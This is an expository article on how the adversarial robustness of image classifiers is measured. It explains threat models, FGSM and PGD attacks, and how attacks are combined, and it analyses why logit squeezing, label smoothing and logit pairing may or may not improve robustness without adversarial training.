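# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers that are not adversarially trained: logit regularization and other defences under different evaluation protocols

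## How accuracy under attack is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that changing the pixels of a correctly classified image by amounts a person hardly notices can make the network misclassify it. The paper called these altered images adversarial examples. The changes have to be chosen carefully. On handwritten digits, chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

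Researchers have since proposed many defences. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images, has the best record but is slow. Of the defences that do without it, logit regularization takes the least computation. It adds a penalty during training that keeps the network's output scores small or close together. Different groups have reported accuracies for it under attack ranging from nearly zero to higher than adversarial training's. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they tested it.

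### Scores, probabilities and the loss

For an image $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

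The loss is close to zero when the network puts nearly all the probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward zero. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to lower the loss, while most attacks adjust the image's pixels to raise it.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.84 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.17. Halving every logit leaves the decision the same but lowers the probability to 0.63 and raises the loss to 0.46. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the cross-entropy, while multiplying them changes both the loss and its gradient. An attack that maximizes the cross-entropy therefore depends on the scale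 of the logits, which logit regularization acts on, even though scale alone doesn't affect which images the network gets right.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness is hard to test without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim without one is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

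Measured accuracy depends partly on the attack's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Because this is harder, a network tends to look more robust when the test pushes each image towards one randomly chosen class. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) used untargeted attacks on two datasets and random targets on a third, so its three sets of figures are not directly comparable.

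Capability usually means a limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the image. The commonest limit uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$$

The perturbation budget is written $\varepsilon$. Some work measures it with the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so 8, 8/255 and 0.031 are practically the same budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes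 that leaderboard as the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the usual budget is much larger, at 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale or 76.5 levels out of 255, because the images are nearly pure black and white. Mosbach and colleagues allowed 16 levels on CIFAR-10, double the leaderboard's budget, and a network that stays accurate at 8 may well lose most of its accuracy at 16.

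Results at a single budget are thus weak evidence. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) makes this point about attacks, which may do well at one $\varepsilon$ and poorly at another. The usual remedy is to plot accuracy against the budget, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) did for 16 defended models. Large budgets also provide a check on the attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on the 0 to 1 scale, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and a higher reported accuracy means that the attack has failed.

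### Robust accuracy, and why nobody measures it directly

Within a threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. For $N$ images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$,

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \,\#\Big\{\, i : \ \arg\max_k z_k(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

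The exact value is hard to compute because the definition covers all perturbations, and there are far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules it out for large ones.

An attack tries a limited number of perturbations per image. If one of them makes the network err, the image is not robust, but if none does, a perturbation that the attack never tried might still work. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the robust ones and possibly some that are not robust, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues stress that this bound can be arbitrarily loose. Many papers nonetheless report accuracy under attack as "robust accuracy".

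The bound can tighten even for closely examined models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) reports results for new combinations of attacks on 45 leading defences from the RobustBench leaderboard. The attacks were not tuned to individual defences, yet they improved on the best evaluation then known for 29 of them.

A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the proof method may fail on an image that is in fact robust. Croce and Hein report a case where this bound nearly meets the upper bound from attacks. At a budget of 0.3, one MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under their attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of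 0.64 percentage points. But its developers had trained it with certification in mind. For networks trained in other ways, the certified figure is often far too low to be informative, and evaluators have to rely on attacks.

### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear model to show how an attack can find a good perturbation among so many. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.01$ give an increase of 0.96, although each value moves by only 3% of its range. If the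 directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum would typically change by about 0.02.

Close to a given image a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient of the loss in the role of the weights. Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

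The attack requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, but the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to how the loss changes near $x'$.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

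$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has changed by more than the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The pixel can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and the next step raises it to 109, the projection returns it to 108.

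Besides the step size and the number of steps, the attacker chooses where to begin. With a random start, $x^0$ is a random point within the budget instead of the original image. With restarts, the attacker repeats the attack from different random points and counts an image as broken if any run breaks it. These settings affect the measured accuracy even of a sound defence. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network adversarially and attacked it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM. Forty steps of PGD reduced it to 93.2%, a hundred steps to 91.8%, and a hundred steps with 20 restarts to 89.3%. Each figure under attack is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within the budget, so the lowest is the best one to report.

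Accuracy should never rise when the attacker puts in more effort. If it does, the test is flawed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined one such case, the published evaluation of a defence called Sabre, in which accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under the single step of FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. For those networks, extra restarts could add only a little. Other training methods, though, can produce a loss surface on which only an occasional start finds an adversarial example. This is one form of gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. A defender cannot avoid this problem by limiting the attacker to a few steps, because, as Carlini and colleagues remark,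 few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Adversarial training, and what "without" it rules out

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each image:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big)$$

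In practice nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so training uses PGD to approximate it. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10, so each update needed eight pairs of passes instead of one. On MNIST they used 40 steps, which required 41 pairs. Penalizing the logits of clean images is appealing mainly because it requires no attack during training.

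A defence counts as free of adversarial training if no attack runs against the network while it learns. This excludes the full procedure above and versions that mix in clean images, such as the loss Goodfellow et al. used, half from clean images and half from FGSM images, and the half-and-half batches that Mosbach et al. label "50% AT". It also excludes adversarial logit pairing, which resembles logit regularization but compares the logits of a clean image with those of an attacked copy, which must be generated during training.

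Training on random noise is allowed, and the logit-regularized networks in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments did learn from images with added Gaussian noise. An early control experiment suggests that this does not amount to adversarial training. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images and an adversarially trained one 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, which is about the same as the ordinary network.

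### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning that they need full access to the network to compute the gradient. Carlini and colleagues treat such attacks as the default because one should assume, as cryptographers have long done, that the attacker knows how the defence works. A network that withstands every attacker with full access also withstands those with less, but the converse does not hold.

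A query attack does not use the gradient. The attacker submits images, reads the scores (or only the predicted class), and keeps changes that bring the network closer to an error. Square Attack is a query attack based on random search, which Croce and Hein ran with 5,000 queries per image. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.28% under the best single gradient-based attack.

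In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images on one network, the source, and tries them on another, the target. Some papers call this a "black-box" attack, while others use the term for attacks that query the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the term by the attacker's ability to observe the target's outputs, whereas Mądry and colleagues apply it to images made on a different network without any queries. It is therefore safer to check what the attacker did than to rely on the term.

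A common shortcut in testing is a transfer attack under another name. The evaluator perturbs a test set once, using some convenient network, saves the images, and runs every model on the saved set. This is cheap and looks fair, because all the models face identical images. The trouble is that nobody has searched for the errors of the models under test. Szegedy and colleagues had already fed images made on one network to several others. Perturbed digits that fooled a small two-layer network every time fooled a somewhat larger one in only 6.6% of cases. The results of Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8, put a size on the problem:

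| Attack | Source of the perturbed images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

Testing the network on adversarial examples saved from an ordinary copy of it gives 86.0% accuracy, barely below the clean accuracy. The same attack with the same number of steps gives 50.0% when it can use the network's own gradients. The 86.0% is a fair measure of accuracy against an attacker who knows only an ordinary version of the network, but it overstates robust accuracy by at least 36 points.

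Fixed sets of common corruptions contain images with disturbances that might arise naturally. No attacker is searching for errors, so the RobustBench leaderboard averages accuracy over corruption types and severities.

### One figure from several attacks

Evaluators usually run more than one attack, and should count an image only if it survives all of them, because an attacker can try each attack on the image and keep whichever works. Suppose that of 1,000 test images, 620 survive attack A, 540 survive attack B, and 480 survive both. Another 140 survive only A, 60 survive only B, and both attacks succeed on the remaining 320. The figure to report is 48.0%. The result of the stronger attack (54%) and the average of the two results (58%) are both too high.

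Carlini and colleagues write this per-image worst case as

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x} \ \min_{a} \ f\big(a(x)\big),$$

where $a$ runs over the attacks and $f$ is 1 if the network classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum comes first, image by image, and then the average. All the attacks have to respect the same threat model, otherwise the combined number describes no attacker in particular.

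Accuracy under the strongest single attack is often, but not always, close to accuracy under all the attacks combined. Croce and Hein tested one defended CIFAR-10 network with the four attacks that make up AutoAttack, their fixed test suite. The network's accuracy was 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under the individual attacks, and 29.35% under all four combined. The average of the four individual figures is 47.0%, which overstates the network's robustness because the weak attacks raise it. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for reporting average performance over multiple attacks.

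Readers can misinterpret results if they overlook which images were counted or how many were tested. Some papers report an attack success rate instead of an accuracy, and for untargeted attacks *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* calculates that rate only over images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network has a clean accuracy of 80% and the attack makes it misclassify half of the images it had classified correctly, the success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 40%. Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on a sample. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 images, and the robustness tests in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack on 1,024. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between defences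 tested on separate samples may be due to chance.

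## What logit regularization does to a classifier

Logit regularization acts only during training. The trained network has the same layers as an ordinary one, but its weights differ because the training loss contained an extra term or used softer targets. The extra term adds little computation because it uses only the logits, which are ten numbers per image for CIFAR-10.

### Pairing, squeezing and smoothing

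Clean logit pairing began as a control experiment. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were developing a defence that pulls together the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy, and they wanted to know how much the pairing contributed on its own. So they also paired clean images at random, which meant that the two images in a pair usually came from different classes. For a batch of $m$ images, and leaving aside weight decay, the loss is

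$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \big\| z(x_i) - z(x_{i+m/2}) \big\|_2^2,$$

where $z(x)$ is the vector of logits for image $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two paired images have logits (4, 2, 1) and (1, 5, 0), the differences are 3, −3 and 1, and the pair adds 19 to the sum.

Penalizing the squared distance between the logits of random pairs of images works against classification, which requires different logits for a cat and a truck. Averaged over pairs, this distance equals twice the variance of the logits across images, summed over the classes. The penalty therefore pulls the logits of all images towards a common average, while the cross-entropy keeps them from becoming identical. The penalty does not constrain the average itself, because adding the same vector to every image's logits leaves the distances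 unchanged.

Kannan and his co-authors had expected little from random pairs and were surprised by the results. They guessed that the network was learning smaller logits and so avoiding overconfidence, and they tested the guess by penalizing the norm of the logits directly. They called this logit squeezing and described it only in words. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, write it with a squared norm:

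$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\|z(x_i)\big\|_2^2 \Big).$$

Halving the logits (4, 2, 1) cuts their squared norm from 21 to 5.25. The penalty depends only on the size of the logit vector, so it is the same for (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the cross-entropy determines which logit is largest. The loss for a single image is lowest where the two terms balance, and there Kanai et al. derive $z_y = (1-p_y)/\lambda$ for the correct class and $z_k = -p_k/\lambda$ for the others. Solving these equations for ten classes shows that the correct logit exceeds the others by 3.78 when $\lambda = 0.05$ and by 1.49 when $\lambda = 0.5$.

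Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy and changes its target. Ordinary training asks for probability 1 on the correct class. With smoothing strength $s$, the target is $1-s$ for the correct class, and the other $K-1$ classes share $s$ equally:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k, \qquad q_y = 1-s, \qquad q_k = \frac{s}{K-1} \ \text{ for } k \neq y.$$

Adding a constant to all the logits of an image does not change its probabilities, so smoothing constrains the gaps between logits but not the logits themselves. Kannan and colleagues point out that smoothing allows very large logits as long as the probabilities stay smooth. With ten classes and $s=0.1$, a logit of 1004.39 for the correct class and 1000 for each of the others almost minimize the smoothing loss. The squared norm of those logits is about ten million, so squeezing would rule them out.

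It may seem a stretch to call a change of target a logit penalty, but Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show that the two are the same thing. Mixing the usual target with a uniform distribution, in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, gives the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,L + \alpha \Big( \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} z_k \Big).$$

The bracket is smallest when all the logits are equal, and it grows as the largest logit pulls away from the average.

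| Method | Change to training | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | Adds the squared distance between the logits of two random clean images | A vector added to the logits of every image |
| Logit squeezing | Adds the squared norm of each image's logits | Which class has the large logit |
| Label smoothing | Replaces the target of 1 by $1-s$ and spreads $s$ over the wrong classes | A constant added to all the logits of an image |

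Regularization strengths can't be compared directly between papers, because the formulas differ. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) multiply their squeezing coefficient by the norm of a whole batch of logits, not the squared norm. They also smooth labels towards a uniform distribution over all classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, their smoothing strength of 0.75 therefore gives the correct class a target of 0.325, while the formula above gives it 0.25.

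### The best gap under label smoothing

Cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. The softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, so at the optimum the gap between the correct logit and any other is

$$z_y - z_k = \ln \frac{q_y}{q_k} = \ln \frac{(1-s)(K-1)}{s}.$$

For ten classes and $s = 0.1$ this is $\ln 81$, or 4.39, and for $s = 0.75$ it is $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

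| Strength $s$ | Best gap, 10 classes | Best gap, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.79 | 9.19 |
| 0.1 | 4.39 | 6.79 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 3.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.40 |

With ten classes, $s=0.9$ gives every class the same target, so the labels carry no information. With a hundred classes, the same strength still leaves the true class's target clearly above the others, because the smoothed probability is spread over more classes. A fixed $s$ is therefore a weaker constraint on a dataset with many classes.

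*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) compares the logits of two CIFAR-10 networks on test images. The logits covered a range of about 20 without smoothing and about 1.2 with $s=0.75$. The smaller range is close to the theoretical 1.10 but slightly above it, as one would expect, because a range over many images includes outliers. The smoothed logits also fell into two tight groups, one for correct classes and one for wrong ones.

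Ordinary cross-entropy has no finite optimal gap between logits. The gap given by the formula grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero, and Kanai and colleagues prove that at least one optimal logit is infinite under one-hot targets. Training can always lower the loss by pushing the logits further apart, so the range of 20 reflects how far the weights had moved when training ended.

### Why smaller logits are not enough

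Take a trained network and divide the weights and biases of its last layer by 16. Every logit shrinks to a sixteenth of its value, and a range of 20 becomes 1.25, about what Summers and Dinneen measured after smoothing. But for any constant $c > 0$,

$$\arg\max_k \frac{z_k(x+\delta)}{c} = \arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta),$$

so the network gives the same answer as before to every image, clean or perturbed. Robust accuracy depends on the logits only through this choice of the largest, and it is therefore exactly the same at every budget. Attacks that follow the cross-entropy may have more trouble, but every adversarial example is still where it was.

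Smaller logits cannot by themselves raise robust accuracy. If a penalty on the logits does raise it, then it must have changed the shape of the function from pixels to logits. Shafahi and his co-authors have a simple way to express this. Suppose the logits change linearly near an image. The most damaging step of size $\varepsilon$ then reduces the gap between the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $k$ by $\varepsilon$ times the summed absolute differences of the two gradients, and the smallest budget that closes the gap is

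$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}.$$

With a gap of 10 and a denominator of 400, the attacker needs a budget of 0.025, or 6.4 levels out of 255. Dividing all the logits by 16 leaves the budget unchanged, since 0.625/25 is also 0.025. To increase the budget the attacker needs, training has to reduce the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator. It can do so by making the gradients smaller, or by making them more alike, so that a perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the competing ones.

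The formula is an approximation, and a test by the same group suggests that it is more reliable in some cases than in others. They compared the percentage of images that the formula predicts will still be classified correctly under attack with the accuracy measured in an actual attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8, the prediction was 55.0% and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. For MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the figures were 56.7% and 95.3%. The paper calls the MNIST prediction a good ballpark figure, but the gap is too large for it to be of much use.

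Shafahi and colleagues became interested in logit regularization after using this formula to examine adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training narrowed the gap between the correct logit and the rest, rather than widening it as one might expect, but it shrank the gradients by much more, so the ratio of gap to gradient size rose. The logits also became smaller, and more so when the attack used in training was stronger. This suggested that shrinking the logits directly might also shrink the gradients.

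On MNIST, label smoothing alone, with a strength of 0.75, made the gradients smaller, but the logit gap also shrank sharply and the estimated robustness dropped slightly, so the effect was close to mere rescaling. Combining label smoothing with Gaussian noise on the training images sharply reduced the difference between the gradients, which became smaller and pointed in more similar directions. Logit squeezing with noise made the gradients smaller without aligning them, and it widened the gap a little. The proposed explanation is that a penalty on clean images constrains the network only at those images, and noise extends the constraint to the surrounding inputs, where an attacker searches. Kannan and colleagues had also needed Gaussian noise for their best results with clean logit pairing.

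However, a change in the function's shape is not necessarily an improvement. The formula uses only the gradient at the clean image, so it ignores how the function curves farther away. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing and logit squeezing can create many local peaks, which would make any estimate based only on the clean image unreliable.

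Kanai and colleagues tested more directly whether small logits suffice. They inserted a hyperbolic tangent just before the softmax, so that the logits became $\gamma\tanh(u_k)$ and could not exceed a chosen constant $\gamma$. The logits stay small, but the inputs $u_k$ to the tangent can grow without limit, and in theory training drives them to infinity. Because the tangent is an increasing function, the network predicts the same classes as it would without it. The CIFAR-10 networks with small logits but large $u_k$ were vulnerable to attack. Among networks trained with squeezing or smoothing, those with an average logit norm above about seven had almost no accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at a budget of 4/255. A small norm thus went with higher accuracy under attack when the penalty changed the network itself, but did not help when a function at the end only compressed the output. Kanai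 and colleagues leave open why small logits help.

A function with a finite Lipschitz constant has a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. A network whose best logits are infinite cannot have such a limit, so finite logits are necessary for this kind of smoothness, though far from sufficient.

### What the penalty does in a linear classifier

For deep networks there is no full account of how a logit penalty changes the function. Beck and colleagues work one out for linear classifiers, where scale and shape come apart cleanly. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm1$, the classifier has a single logit $z = w \cdot x$ and predicts the class from its sign. The length of the weight vector $w$ sets the scale of the logits, and its direction alone determines every prediction. The loss for one image is

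$$\ell(z) = (1-\alpha)\log\big(1+e^{-yz}\big) + \alpha f(z),$$

where $f$ is any convex penalty that treats positive and negative logits alike, such as $z^2$.

Without the penalty, the loss always falls as $yz$ grows. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, the weights grow forever, and earlier work showed that their direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. With even a small penalty, the loss has its minimum at a finite value $z^*$. The loss now rises as $yz$ moves away from $z^*$ in either direction, so training pushes $yz$ for all the images as close to $z^*$ as possible, and the logits cluster. With more than two classes, each class has its own target, with a high value for the correct logit and equal low values for the rest. This matches the two tight groups that Summers and Dinneen saw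 in their deep network.

When the data are normally distributed, the logits are too, so the average loss depends only on their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Because the loss is convex, a larger $\sigma$ at the same $\mu$ always increases the average loss. Lengthening $w$ multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor, so the ratio $\sigma/\mu$ depends only on the direction of $w$, and the best direction minimizes this ratio. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical solution that weighs the difference between the classes against the scatter within them. It does not depend on the form or strength of the penalty. In simulations with heavier-tailed data, the direction changed abruptly as soon as $\alpha$ rose above zero and then stayed nearly constant, while the length of $w$ kept changing with $\alpha$.

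The change of direction can improve clean accuracy. In an idealized case with no noise along the direction that separates the classes, a classifier with $d$ inputs and a logit penalty reaches perfect test accuracy when trained on more than $d$ examples. Without the penalty, the known threshold is $2d$ examples.

Beck and his co-authors also prove that, with a logit penalty and more training examples than input dimensions, test accuracy does not depend on the size of the noise at right angles to the signal. This noise is random and affects training and test data alike. If it doubles, retraining halves the corresponding weights and leaves every logit unchanged. The proof does not carry over to adversarial perturbations, because an attacker chooses the most harmful direction after the weights are fixed.

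One can check directly what matters for an attack on such a classifier. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that flips the prediction for a correctly classified image has size

$$\frac{y\,(w \cdot x)}{\|w\|_1},$$

in which the length of $w$ cancels. Whether a penalty helps thus depends on whether Fisher's direction is harder to attack than the one it replaces, and the theory is silent on this. There is even some reason for doubt. The direction with the largest margin is by definition the one that keeps the closest training image as far from the boundary as possible in the $\ell_2$ norm, and any other direction brings some training image closer.

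The two main predictions also held on features from a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. When only a linear classifier was trained on the frozen features, accuracy again jumped and then levelled off, and the classifier was less sensitive to the noise at right angles. It is still unknown how a penalty affects the features when the whole network trains together, as it does in every defence discussed here.

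### Adversarial logit pairing, a borderline case

The defence that Kannan and colleagues originally set out to build adds to the loss the squared distance between the logits of each clean image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$. Training still has to generate the attacked copies even in a variant that Mosbach and colleagues tested, in which the cross-entropy uses only clean images and the copies enter through the pairing term alone. But part of what the pairing does is logit regularization, as Summers and Dinneen show by expanding the square:

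$$\|z(x) - z(x')\|^2 = \|z(x)\|^2 - 2\,z(x)\cdot z(x') + \|z(x')\|^2.$$

The first and last terms are logit squeezing penalties on the clean and attacked images. Only the middle term, an inner product, involves both images. For logits of (4, 2, 1) before the attack and (2, 3, 1) after it, the three terms are 21, −30 and 14, which sum to 5. Halving all the logits would reduce the penalty to 1.25 without making the network treat the two images any more alike.

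Their second argument is about the gradients. An attack normally lowers the correct logit, so the pairing term pushes that logit down on the clean image and up on the attacked one. The cross-entropy on the attacked image already pushes the correct logit up, typically with about ten times the weight. The pairing therefore mainly adds a downward push on the correct logit for the clean image and an upward push on the logits of the wrong classes, which is much the same as what label smoothing does.

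To see how much of the benefit comes from this side effect, Summers and Dinneen trained CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, with and without pairing. Pairing cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. They then kept adversarial training but replaced pairing with logit squeezing at various strengths. At the best strength, squeezing recovered slightly more than half of the accuracy that pairing had gained against a 10-step PGD attack. The rest of the gain would come from the comparison between the two images. Adding squeezing on top of pairing lowered the accuracy at every strength they tried, which fits the idea that pairing already provides as much regularization as the network can use. The estimate of slightly more than half is rough, because the experiment covers one architecture and one dataset, and ten steps is a modest attack.

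Later work has gone on using constraints on the logits inside adversarial training, in two rather different ways. Kanai and colleagues replaced the hyperbolic tangent with a function that rises to a peak and then falls back slightly:

$$g(u) = 2\sigma(u) - 1 + 2u\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function peaks at about 1.2 near $u = 2.4$, so its optimal inputs are finite, as are its optimal outputs. In the trained networks, the largest inputs settled at about 2.4. The function works with or without adversarial training. It leaves the loss unchanged, which its designers think suits adversarial training better than an added penalty, because a penalty might interfere with the process in which the attack raises the loss and training lowers it.

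Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, removed the size of the logits from the comparison. They divide each logit vector by its own norm before measuring the squared distance between the vectors for the clean and attacked images. The two norm terms in the expansion then always equal 1, so only the angle between the vectors matters. The new term also gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure. In their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of one large architecture, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.35% with no pairing term, 52.35% with the original one and 53.83% with the normalized one. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the figures were 29.47%, 28.94% and 30.07%. These results fit poorly with the idea that pairing helps mostly by making the logits smaller, although the networks,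 the attack and the rest of the training all differ from those of Summers and Dinneen.

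## The case that logit regularization can replace adversarial training

According to Kannan and colleagues, adversarial training was in early 2018 the only defence of its kind that a group of experienced attackers had tried and failed to break. It also took too much computing power for most researchers to use on large photographs. That March, Kannan and colleagues reported that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing came close to adversarial training under a standard attack, and they hoped for defences that would be "essentially free". Summers and Dinneen reported in June 2019 that label smoothing alone did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10. In October 2019 Shafahi and colleagues made the strongest claim, that logit squeezing and label smoothing could match or beat adversarial training on some datasets, and offered an explanation.

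These results are dated because they predate AutoAttack and the main supporting figures come from attacks of 40 steps or fewer. But the argument behind them is serious. It combines a calculation of what makes a network hard to attack, an observation about how adversarial training achieves this, and measurements on networks trained with a fraction of the computation that adversarial training needs.

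### Deriving the linear estimate

The formula for the smallest successful perturbation, the logit gap divided by the size of the gradient difference, follows from a straight-line approximation. Let $m = z_y - z_k$ be the gap between the correct logit and that of some wrong class $k$, and let $g = \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k$ be the difference between their gradients at the clean image. After a small perturbation $\delta$ the gap is approximately

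$$z_y(x+\delta) - z_k(x+\delta) \approx m + g \cdot \delta.$$

The attacker wants to make this negative. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, pixel $j$ can lower the sum by at most $\varepsilon |g_j|$, which it does by moving against the sign of $g_j$. Over all the pixels the largest possible reduction is $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, so the wrong class overtakes the correct one when

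$$\varepsilon > \frac{m}{\|g\|_1}.$$

With several wrong classes, the smallest of these ratios counts.

The $\ell_1$ norm appears because the budget limits each pixel separately. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives the general rule that computing the distance from a point to a flat boundary requires dividing by the dual of the norm that measures the distance. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) had already derived the $\ell_2$ version of the estimate, also as a first-order approximation.

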